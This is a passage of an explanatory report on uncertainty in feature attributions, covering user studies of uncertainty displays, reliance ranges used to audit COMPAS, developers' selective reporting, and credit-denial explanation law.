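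For Alice, the relevant check is a ranking test on the classifier used to refuse her. Each sample needs new background rows so that the test accounts for the noise they add. If the test confirms a set of four top features, the lender can name them as the largest contributors under its chosen definition, even if other good classifiers would give a different four. A researcher making a claim about borrowers in general would have to control the sampling error within each model and then check whether the claim holds across the good models.

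## Whether people decide better when shown the uncertainty

A lender can put an interval on every attribution, or name four reasons without ranking them, but it takes experiments with people to find out whether loan officers then make better decisions. These experiments measure several outcomes, and an improvement in one often leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse.

### What would count as a better decision

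| Outcome | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Quiz questions about the explanation, or interviews |
| Trust | Ratings of the system |
| Confidence | Ratings of one's own decision |
| Time | Seconds per decision |
| Agreement | Share of cases in which the person follows the model |
| Overreliance | Share of the model's wrong predictions that the person follows |
| Accuracy | Share of the person's decisions that are right |

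Trust and confidence can rise while decisions get worse, and time is a cost. Agreement is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, these quantities are linked by

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-o)$$

where p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is the person's agreement with it in those cases, and o is overreliance.

Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and a loan officer follows 90% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. The officer decides correctly by following a right prediction in 72% of cases and by rejecting a wrong one in 8%, so the officer's accuracy is 80%. A new display makes the officer more sceptical, and the two rates of following fall to 80% and 40%. Overreliance, the rate of following wrong predictions, has dropped by 20 points, but accuracy has also fallen, to 64% + 12% = 76%. Lower overreliance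 therefore helps only if the officer doesn't reject too many right predictions. The best single test is accuracy on a realistic mix of right and wrong predictions, or total cost if a bad loan costs more than a lost customer.

Even the accuracy of people's decisions may not reflect the main use of an interval on an attribution. Alice's classifier gave a 94% probability that she was a bad risk, but its explanations kept changing. A loan officer who saw wide intervals around her attributions would have no new reason to doubt the prediction, though they would have reason to check several items in her file instead of one, and not to tell her that saving more would help. The experiments below mostly measured whether people accepted a prediction, not what they did with the reasons for it.

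### The wine experiment

The most direct test is *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021), which studied uncertainty caused by imprecise inputs. If a wine's alcohol reading may be off by one percentage point, the software samples many possible readings and computes an attribution for each. One display, called Show, plots these attributions as a violin plot over the attribution bar, widest at the most common values.

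Their alternative, Suppress, changes the attributions themselves. It adds a penalty to LIME's regression:

$$\sum_{x'} \pi(x')\,\bigl(f(x') - w^{\top}x'\bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_d \sigma_d^2\, w_d^2$$

The first sum is LIME's usual weighted error over the perturbations x′. In the second, σ_d is the standard deviation of the error in feature d, w_d is the feature's coefficient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero for a feature measured without error.

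If the perturbed features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights π sum to one, the penalty divides each coefficient by 1 + λσ_d². With λ = 4 and σ_d = 0.5, it halves the coefficient. If the features are correlated in the perturbed sample, the coefficients of other features can grow to offset part of the reduction. For one wine, suppression shrank the attribution for alcohol from +2.5 to +1.3 and the one for vinegar taint from −1.2 to −0.5. The attribution for sulphates rose from 0.5 to 0.7 and the one for sulphur dioxide from 0.9 to 1.4. A combined display, ShowSuppress, gives the suppressed attributions with their remaining uncertainty.

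Wang and colleagues first interviewed 12 people from a university, 11 of them students, as the participants used several of the displays. Many said that seeing the uncertainty of each attribution helped them understand the system. One had thought the ±1.9 on the total score was "a random estimation" until she saw the uncertainty for each feature.

Others misread the numbers or used them selectively. One interviewee became less sure of the score after seeing its uncertainty broken down by feature, although the total uncertainty had not changed. Two subtracted the uncertainty to allow for the worst case, while another added it to justify accepting a borderline wine. One woman believed a low level of vinegar taint should raise the score, but the display gave it an attribution of −0.1 ± 1.0. She used the margin to make the attribution positive and raised her estimate by one point.

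The controlled experiment used the same task with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 270 who started, 147 passed a screening quiz and finished, and the analysis included 131. They acted as quality inspectors who had to estimate each wine's score out of 100 and accept the wine if the score was above 50. The system gave them five chemical readings and a predicted score, each with its uncertainty. Each participant judged 15 wines with each of two displays, out of five displays in total. The fifth display had no attributions.

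The experiment showed uncertainty as a ± number next to each bar, giving half the width of a 90% interval. The team used these numbers instead of violin plots because many lay users in an online pilot had trouble learning to read the plots. The table compares the four displays that included attributions. In the ratings, 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree".

| Display | Correct decisions out of 15 | Trust | Confidence |
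|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attributions | 12.6 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Show | 12.0 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Suppress | 13.9 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| ShowSuppress | 13.6 | 1.87 | No significant change |

Showing the uncertainty did not significantly change accuracy, but it raised the time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds. Suppression added about 1.3 correct decisions out of 15 without significantly increasing the time taken. ShowSuppress was no slower than the ordinary display. Its accuracy was significantly higher than Show's, but not significantly higher than the ordinary display's. The paper also reports very large values of Cohen's f², a standardised effect size, from 0.98 to 2.91. These describe how well whole statistical models fit, including the differences between participants, so the number of extra correct decisions is a better guide to the effect of the display.

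The claim that showing uncertainty improves understanding depends on the interviews, because the controlled experiment did not compare understanding across displays. The experiment's average results may also hide differences between people. With Show, the scores participants gave differed from the system's by an average of 2.1 points among those who tolerated uncertainty well and 3.6 points among those who tolerated it less. This analysis was exploratory and split participants at the median score on a short questionnaire.

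The main limitation is that every prediction was on the correct side of 50. In the formula above, p was 1, so a participant's accuracy was the same as their agreement with the system. Any display that made people defer more to the system would therefore have looked like an improvement, and the experiment could not measure overreliance. Wang and colleagues expect suppressed explanations to produce misplaced trust when the prediction is wrong.

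Suppression also changed the total score that participants saw. The score was recalculated from the suppressed values, with a smaller ± next to it, and participants could hover over the display to compare it with the original. Their own estimates tended to be closer to the recalculated score. They may have decided better because of this more certain total, and not because of the attribution bars.

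The paper recommends moderate suppression, but this is a judgement about what is prudent, because neither study with people compared different strengths. Most interviewees accepted strong suppression, even when it reduced an attribution almost to zero, while one wanted the attribution cut by only about half. Only two of the five readings were uncertain, and the results apply only to imprecise inputs. They do not show how people respond when attributions change because of sampling, retraining or the choice among good models.

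### Whether suppression is honest

A suppressed attribution does not describe what the model did. Wang and colleagues changed only the explanation in their experiment, so a prediction that relied heavily on alcohol still relied on it after suppression. The display made that prediction look more reliable, even though the imprecise alcohol reading made it less so. One interviewee trusted the system more because she thought suppression would "eliminate the uncertainty in Alcohol and Vinegar Taint measurement", but it did not change the measurements.

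The same display could harm a loan applicant. Suppose a lender has only a rough figure for her income, and the model rejects her application mainly because that figure is low. A suppressed explanation would understate the role of income and give more weight to her savings. She would then have less reason to send in a payslip, even though it might have changed the decision.

The paper does report that suppression makes explanations more faithful, but it uses an unusual definition. It asks how well the explanation, when applied to a noisy reading x + ε, reproduces the model's prediction for the original reading x. If the errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared distance is

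$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - w^{\top}(x+\varepsilon))^2\bigr] = \bigl(f(x) - w^{\top}x\bigr)^2 + \sum_d \sigma_d^2\, w_d^2$$

The last term is the same sum that the suppression method penalises, so an explanation that leaves out uncertain features has a built-in advantage on this measure, even if the model depends on those features.

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's faithfulness (how closely it reflects the model's computation) from its plausibility to the reader and its usefulness for a task. By these definitions, suppression may make an explanation more useful by making it less faithful.

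A lender could avoid the conflict by applying the penalty when it trains the model. The model would then rely less on imprecise features, and an ordinary explanation would be accurate. Wang and colleagues tried this in simulations but left it out of the experiment, because a retrained model would make different predictions, which would have affected trust. Where retraining is impossible, they advise showing the unsuppressed explanation as the primary one and the suppressed explanation as a supplement, and reminding users of the difference.

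### A second model that disagrees

An interval can show that an explanation is uncertain, and so can a competing model's prediction, presented with its own explanation. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested the second approach by asking participants to decide whether hotel reviews were real or fake, a task on which the model was often wrong. The reviews came from a set of 1,600, half from TripAdvisor and half by paid writers who had seen only the hotel's name and website.

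The team trained two models on the words in the reviews. The reference model, a linear classifier, was 87% accurate, and the alternative, a small neural network, was 79% accurate. They disagreed on 32 reviews, or 10% of the test set. The experiment used 20 of these, including eight that the reference model got wrong. LIME picked the 15 most important words for each model's prediction.

Everyone saw the same 20 reviews and the same predictions from the reference model. The 178 participants in the analysis were divided randomly among four displays, with about 45 people each:

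- the prediction alone
- the prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted
- the prediction and its supporting words, followed by the other model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that
- the prediction, with one model's supporting and opposing words highlighted in different colours

Participants who saw the opposing model followed significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than those who saw a single supporting explanation (p < 0.001). They also followed fewer than those who saw both kinds of evidence from one model (p = 0.009), so the extra highlighting alone cannot explain the result. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Participants who saw the opposing model trusted the system least, which was sensible because the system was right only 60% of the time.

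Reingold and colleagues later tested 45 more people without help from any model. These participants were 61% accurate, about the same as those with help. Their agreement with the hidden predictions, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.12, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single explanation raised agreement to 0.34. With the opposing model added, agreement was close to the level without help, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on only one of the 20 reviews, so people who saw both models seem to have made up their own minds.

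Because accuracy did not change, the participants' gains on the eight wrong predictions were offset by about equal losses on the 12 right ones. With p = 0.6, accuracy is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − o), where p is the share of predictions that are right, a is the rate of agreement with right predictions, and o is overreliance, the rate of agreement with wrong ones. If accuracy stays exactly the same while overreliance falls by 15 points, agreement with right predictions must fall by 10 points.

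That exchange would be worse with a more reliable reference model, and if the model were right in 75% of the cases, the same changes would lower accuracy by almost four points. It is unclear from the paper's figures how often the reference model is right when the two models disagree. If both accuracies refer to the same 320 test reviews, it should be right in about 29 of the 32 disagreements. But the experiment used eight disagreements in which it was wrong, so it can have been right in at most 24. Either way, the team chose the 20 reviews to balance right and wrong predictions more evenly, so the reference model would be right more often in normal use than in the experiment.

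### The opposing prediction or its explanation

The experiment cannot show whether participants responded to the opposing explanation or only to learning that another model disagreed, because every display that gave the opposite prediction also highlighted the words behind it. Stating that "another model predicts that this review is real" might have reduced overreliance just as much without any feature attributions.

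Participants' comments fit both possibilities. Some who saw the opposing model said they distrusted the suggestions, but the disagreement alone could explain this. A few followed whichever model had more highlighted text, so they used the explanations, though not in a way that reflects the quality of the evidence. One participant found most of the highlighted words unhelpful and relied mainly on their own reading.

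The team's method of making opposing models on demand is another reason to test the two parts separately. They briefly retrained a neural network on a single review with the label reversed. This changed the prediction for about 80% of the test reviews, while overall accuracy stayed near 88%. For about a fifth of the reviews, the change took fewer than five training steps, and the old and new models then had nearly the same important words, with an average overlap of 0.95 out of 1. A reader would see opposite conclusions with almost identical reasons, so the explanation would add little to the disagreement.

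If a lender can produce an opposing model for most applicants, finding one does little to help a loan officer decide which refusals to doubt. The warning would be more useful if it appeared only when good models disagree without being made to, which happened for one review in ten in the hotel task. All 20 reviews in the experiment came with a dissent, so the experiment did not test whether people become more careful when they see one only occasionally.

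### Recent experiments on attention and reliance

More recent experiments measure how people respond to explanations or to a model's stated confidence. The ones below are indirect evidence because none of them put intervals on feature attributions.

People may often not look at an explanation long enough to notice an uncertainty interval. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a choice, saw the system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final decision. The analysis covers 283 people with 15 cases each. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation.

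The team also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. They were not simply careless, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions, and those who decided quickly did no worse. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the system's suggestion matched everyone's first choice. Across all cases, participants spent about half as long on a suggestion that matched their own view as on one that didn't. Readers may therefore skip an interval attached to an explanation that confirms what they already think.

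When the system disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI. They switched to the system's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In one experiment, different ways of showing a language model's uncertainty changed people's behaviour in opposite directions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw uncertainty as a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each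 step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

| Display | Agreement with the answer | Confidence in own decision, out of 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the answers more, and the experiment found no evidence that this effect depended on whether the answer was right. Showing an uncertainty score for each step had no significant effect on agreement, but people who saw the scores clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches than people who saw no uncertainty. They targeted their searches better, searching more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. People who saw no uncertainty showed no significant difference between the two cases.

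Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the groups. A lender could conclude that the scores for each step had made people suitably cautious if it measured only confidence, or complacent if it measured only checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy failed to improve partly because the scores were often overconfident. The three displays also used different graphics and different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of the differences.

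The model's confidence in a prediction, as well as the explanation, can affect how well people decide. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with help from a model. Everyone saw the model's confidence, together with either feature attributions or a general description of how the model works, such as a rule. When the model was right, high confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8, and feature attributions multiplied them by about 1.5.

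When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, attributions reduced overreliance among people who reported less enjoyment of effortful thinking and increased it among those who reported more. This pattern comes from only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The effect sizes are also uncertain, because the paper's text gives rates of copying the model between 11% and 28%, while its regression table implies rates of 62% to 81% for the job task.

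These results suggest that readers may not divide simply into analytical ones who use an interval well and others who ignore it. They also suggest that tests of intervals on attributions should keep the prediction's stated confidence fixed. If the confidence changes along with what is shown about the attributions, as it did when the wine experiment suppressed them, researchers can't tell which change people responded to.

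### Choosing a display

Even without uncertainty, people misread attribution charts. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested 546 people, recruited from among those with at least a bachelor's degree, on explanations of predicted house prices. Each person answered nine questions about each of two charts. The experiments compared three designs:

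- a bar chart with one bar per feature
- a waterfall plot, which joins the bars end to end from the average prediction to the actual one
- a force plot, which sets the positive and negative contributions against each other along a single line

People scored similarly with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though the questions covered the additive property that waterfall plots are designed to show. They scored lower with the force plot in the first experiment, and redesigning it for the second brought no clear improvement. Familiarity with charts made no significant difference, and people who knew more about AI scored slightly lower. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the bar chart.

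The most common mistake was to read an attribution as the effect of changing a feature. When asked what would happen to the price if a feature increased, 91% of participants thought the chart gave them the answer, but Shapley values do not provide it. A reader who makes this mistake could easily take an attribution of 0.20 ± 0.04 as the likely range of effects from changing the feature, and the interval would make that wrong reading look more precise. None of the charts in this study showed uncertainty, which the researchers name as a subject for future work.

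For lay readers, the only evidence in favour of numbers over violin plots is that numbers are easier to learn. In a separate pilot with people screened for their ability to read graphs, violin plots produced more trust than plain bars. More trust is not an improvement in itself, and nobody compared how accurate decisions were with the two formats. A hospital that gives attributions to its statisticians could reasonably choose a different display from a lender writing to applicants.

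Uncertainties shown as numbers can also mislead readers. One of the wine interviewees noticed that the uncertainties of the attributions did not add up to the uncertainty of the score. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so margins of ±3 and ±4 give a total of ±5 instead of ±7. Readers will expect the margins to add up because the attributions do. A short note next to the total could prevent this confusion.

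None of these experiments tested error bars on attributions, although error bars are the obvious way to draw an interval on a bar chart. The arithmetic of repeated refits shows their main weakness, which is that two error bars can overlap widely even when one feature ranks higher in every refit. Wang and colleagues suggest using animated plots that show one possible result after another. They cite a 2015 study by Hullman, Resnick and Adar, which found such plots better than error bars or violin plots for judging whether an order of variables is reliable. The plots in that study did not show feature attributions, but the task is close to deciding whether debt really outweighs income.

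Words could state the same conclusion directly, for example "debt and income both raised the risk, and their order is uncertain". The dropout study is a reason to be careful with text. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read text took about four times as long to consider it, and their odds of switching to the system's answer were 6.5 times as high. With a bar chart of the same information, people took 3.2 times as long and their odds of switching were 4.9 times as high. The comparison is imperfect because Spillner and colleagues tested the no-explanation condition in an earlier round with a simulated system, but used a real model for the text and bar charts. Neither format mentioned uncertainty, so a sentence that admits doubt might be less persuasive than one that does not.

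Researchers have done even less to test how readers use the other formats in this field. Participants in the BayesLIME masking study never saw an interval, and none of the experiments here used a partial-order diagram. The hotel experiment showed two explanations side by side, but they supported opposite predictions, whereas Alice's explanations conflict while the prediction stays the same. A loan officer who saw two of her top-three lists would learn only that the stated reasons may change on the next run, and would have no opposing prediction to consider.

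## What an auditor can conclude from a range

An auditor may need to find out whether a model relies on race, sex or another suspect feature even though its owner will not let outsiders run it. Fisher and colleagues faced this problem with COMPAS, the commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, but they had a public dataset of its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida.

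### Bounding a secret model's reliance on race and sex

Fisher and colleagues analysed 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian, using each defendant's COMPAS score for violent reoffending and five features. They labelled age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony "admissible", and race and sex "inadmissible".

They trained models to predict the COMPAS score itself, not whether the defendant reoffended. A good model in this analysis is therefore one that imitates COMPAS closely. The model class was a flexible kind of regression that compares each defendant with 500 reference defendants:

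$$f(x) = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

Here μ is the average score, and k(x, x_i) is close to 1 when defendant x resembles reference defendant x_i and close to 0 when they differ. Training sets the weights α_i, and a cap on their overall size keeps the predictions from changing too sharply. These models can represent curves and interactions that a linear model cannot.

The team used 500 records to set the cap, the reference model and the tolerance, which was 10% of the cross-validated loss. They then used the other 2,873 records to measure reliance, shuffling each group of features together.

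| Measure | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range over all good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |
| Loss after retraining without these features, divided by loss with them | 0.94 | 1.87 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in the class by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three features raises it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score, and possibly none, and that their role is smaller than that of the other three features. The two ranges do not overlap, but their bootstrap intervals do, between increases of 62% and 73%. Comparing the two bounds within each bootstrap sample would show whether this overlap matters.

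In the last row, a model retrained without race and sex predicted slightly better than the full one. This simpler test does not show that COMPAS ignores them, because it compares only two models, and another good model could still use race heavily. The upper bound of 1.56 limits how heavily a good model could use it.

Whether 1.56 is modest depends on how much error the models had to begin with. Suppose a yes-or-no feature divides defendants into equal halves and shifts the score by b points, and the model's squared error is σ². Shuffling gives half the defendants the wrong value, which adds b² to their average squared error, so

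$$MR = \frac{\sigma^2 + b^2/2}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{b^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A reliance of 1.56 then corresponds to b = 1.06σ. If σ were 2 points on a ten-point scale, the scores of two otherwise identical defendants could differ by about 2.1 points, which most defendants would consider substantial. The reference model's reliance of 1.09 would correspond to a difference of about 0.8 points. An auditor should convert the ratio into points or decisions before describing its size.

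### From the imitations to COMPAS

The ranges apply to COMPAS only if some good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, including through any unmeasured features that stand in for them. An auditor cannot confirm this from the data.

Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption by fitting linear models to simulated data in which the relationship became increasingly curved. Their 95% intervals had adequate coverage up to a moderate level of curvature, the level at which an ordinary bootstrap of a single model began to fail. Both methods failed at the two highest levels, mainly because no good linear model had the right reliance. Larger samples generally made the errors worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value, so an auditor who has chosen an unsuitable model class cannot correct for it by collecting more records.

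The result for race also depends on which features count as admissible. Prior misdemeanour convictions may partly act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups for reasons other than offending. Shuffling race leaves the number of prior offences unchanged, so any influence race has through that number counts as admissible. COMPAS could rely little on race by this measure and still give the two groups very different scores.

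### What each kind of range permits

An auditor has to decide how much reliance on a feature would matter before computing a range. The table uses a limit of 1.05 and invented ranges for the first two rows. It assumes that the range covers the deployed model.

| Range for the suspect feature | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 to 1.60 | The deployed model relies on the feature, as does every good model in the class | Whether the reliance is justified, and whether another class could avoid it |
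| 1.00 to 1.03 | The deployed model does not rely on the feature enough to matter overall | Influence through other features, and effects on a few individuals |
| 1.00 to 1.56 | The deployed model's reliance is no higher than 1.56 | Whether the deployed model relies on the feature at all |

The bottom row shows the COMPAS result for race and sex. Because the deployed version could be at either end of the range, an auditor can report finding no proof of reliance but cannot conclude that the model does not rely on race.

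Such a range can even count against a developer. If the developer's model has a reliance of 1.5, the lower bound shows that an almost equally accurate model exists that does not rely on the feature. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the US disparate impact doctrine, a company can defend a model with discriminatory effects as a business necessity, but may still be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The auditor would have to show that the alternative treats groups more equally, since a model that does not use race can still produce unequal outcomes.

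In lending, the status of this argument is disputed. The amended Regulation B has excluded disparate impact since 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the changes on 29 October.

An auditor who can run the deployed model can measure how much it relies on a feature by shuffling that feature's values in the inputs. The auditor needs the range only to determine whether the developer could have avoided that reliance.

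Direct access is less decisive when the suspect feature is not an input. COMPAS is not known to use race explicitly, and shuffling a feature that a model never receives gives exactly 1.00, even if other inputs closely track it. The auditor should instead compare the scores of people who differ in race but match on legitimate features, and shuffle any inputs that may stand in for race. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

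### Selective reporting and its safeguards

A developer with many good models can deploy the one with the most convenient explanation. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on models that perform equally well but behave differently. They distinguish deliberate choices, such as a training penalty meant to make the model fairer, from arbitrary ones, such as the random seed. A developer can usually judge the effects of an arbitrary choice only after training. Both kinds of choice let developers find fairer or simpler models, but also models that only look better.

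An accurate explanation can mislead an auditor. In the earlier linear example, one good model had coefficients of 0.09 and 0.86 instead of 0.6 and 0.4. If the first feature were postcode and the second a close substitute for it, a lender could deploy this model and truthfully report that postcode hardly mattered. Shuffling the two features together would reveal the model's reliance on the pair.

A developer can also rerun the explanation of a single model. Suppose a suspect feature appears in the top three in 70% of runs. With ten independent runs, the chance that at least one leaves it out of the top three is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. A developer who publishes only such a run has not altered any numbers, but the reader cannot tell that there were nine others.

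A developer can also make an audit inconclusive by widening the tolerance until the range supports hardly any firm conclusions. Narrowing the tolerance or searching only a few models can instead produce a reassuringly low upper bound. In a healthcare case study, Jain and colleagues found that samples of good models missed many ways of allocating places in a programme that were less discriminatory. Failing to find a fairer model in a sample is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

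Four safeguards make these tactics harder:

- Before anyone opens the test data, write down the model class, the loss, the tolerance, the groups of features to shuffle, and the number of reruns with their seeds.
- Publish these choices with the results of every run, including the inconvenient ones.
- Report the tolerance at which each conclusion changes, so that readers can apply a different one.
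- Let the auditor choose the settings or hold back records that the developer has never seen. Otherwise the developer can try many settings privately and register the favourite.

Fisher and colleagues followed much of this advice. They fixed their choices on 500 records and used the rest to measure reliance. Their guarantees also require the model class and the reference model to be chosen in advance. An auditor has more to fix when accuracy is not the only criterion. Ganesh and colleagues define good models by thresholds on several performance measures, and each threshold affects which models qualify.

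### Laws that demand specific reasons

An applicant refused credit in the United States is entitled to the specific principal reasons. Under the rule, as quoted in the BankersOnline thread *reg b adverse action*, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored and include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

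The lender therefore doesn't have to publish attributions or rank the reasons, and it can comply even if their order is uncertain. Uncertainty about which features belong on the list is a real difficulty, because the commentary accepts methods whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, and two runs with no top feature in common can hardly both be similar to the same method.

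For a linear scorecard, SHAP can reproduce both of the commentary's methods exactly, because a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points in the background data. The largest shortfalls match those of one method if the background data covers all applicants, and those of the other if it covers only applicants who barely passed. This equivalence does not hold for models with interactions.

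The duty to give reasons remains despite recent changes. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on these notices, including one about complex algorithms, that the Bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025, but the withdrawal did not repeal the regulation. Colorado will add a duty on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to let customers correct mistakes and show them all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, which can be listed without ranking it.

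Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems. According to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses.

It is unclear when applicants can start relying on this right. The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not name Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right depends on the rules for classifying such systems as high-risk, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that those rules do not apply to them until 2 December 2027. A cautious lender would prepare its explanations now.

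European data protection law already imposes a similar duty. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile contract of ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A range over models that the company could have built would not meet that requirement, because it does not describe the model that assessed her.

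### What to write when reruns disagree

If reruns disagree, as they did for Alice, one option is to tell her so. Hwang and colleagues argue that users should treat a single SHAP run as one draw from a distribution and report the distribution. If Alice's letter confidently lists three reasons when the next run would have produced three others, she might work for a year on the wrong ones. Knowing about the disagreement would also give her grounds to ask for a check.

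The argument against disclosure is that Alice can do nothing about sampling noise, while the lender can remove it. The lender could also use "our explanations vary" as an excuse for not giving reasons, much like "you failed to reach a qualifying score". And a long list of possible reasons could make it hard to find the few that mattered.

The case for a plain list is stronger when the uncertainty comes from noise in the computation, provided that the lender first computes the Shapley values exactly. Alice's application has 16 features, so exact values with all 790 training rows as background would require 65,536 × 790, or about 52 million, model outputs. At the speed of the 24-hour run that Hwang and colleagues report, this would take roughly 80 minutes on one graphics processor. That is too long to do for every applicant but feasible for a disputed refusal, since the lender has 30 days to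 send its decision.

A lender with a larger model can average many runs and test whether the set of top features is stable. If the lender cannot tell which of two features ranks fourth and which ranks fifth, naming both is safer, because the commentary forbids omitting a principal reason but only advises against listing more than four. The letter could read: "The main factors in this decision, in no particular order, were the loan amount, your savings, your checking account and your credit history."

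Once a lender has fixed its model and its definition of a contribution, disagreement with other good models or definitions does not make the reasons for a particular refusal uncertain. The lender should state its definition in its published policy. It should keep the wider range of attributions, across models and definitions, for the auditor, who may ask why it chose that model.

### Testing whether ranges help auditors

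The wine, hotel and dropout experiments tested people who judged individual cases. An auditor judges a whole model, and may have more statistical training and more time. The COMPAS analysis by Fisher and colleagues had no participants, and Hwang and colleagues leave for future work how to communicate variability to non-experts. On this evidence, the case for giving auditors ranges is statistical, because none of these studies measured whether ranges improve auditors' conclusions.

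To test directly what auditors conclude from a range, researchers could build lending models so that they know how much each one relies on a suspect feature. They would randomly assign each auditor to see one good model's reliance on the feature, the range across all good models, or that range with a sentence explaining what auditors can conclude from it. Each auditor would then decide whether the deployed model relies on the feature, does not rely on it, or could do either. Some deployed models should fall outside the class used to compute the range, to test whether a range makes auditors overconfident.

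The scoring has to penalise the answer "could be doing either" when the evidence supports a firm one. Otherwise, auditors who saw ranges could get better scores by never committing to an answer. The main outcomes would be false accusations, false clearances, unnecessary abstentions and time taken. Detecting a fall in false clearances from 30% to 20% with 80% power would take about 290 independent judgements in each group, all of models that do rely on the feature. The study would need more if each auditor judged several models, because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

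### A specimen audit entry

The lender, dates and numbers in this entry are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the lender's risk score rely on postcode? |
| Access | Scores and recorded features for 6,000 applicants; the lender did not allow the auditor to run the model |
| Choices fixed on 3 March, using 1,000 records | Additive models that predict the lender's score; squared error; tolerance of 5% of the reference model's loss; 500 bootstrap samples; reliance below 1.02 counts as negligible |
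| Result on the other 5,000 records | Reference model 1.12; range 1.06 to 1.31; 95% bootstrap interval for the range 1.03 to 1.38 |
| Sensitivity | The range first includes 1.00 at a tolerance of 8% |
| Finding | Every additive model within the tolerance relies on postcode. The lender's model does too, if at least one of these models matches its reliance |
| Not established | Whether postcode stands in for race, whether it decided any individual case, or whether moving house would change an applicant's risk |
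| Next step | The lender should shuffle postcode in the deployed model's inputs under the auditor's supervision and publish every run |
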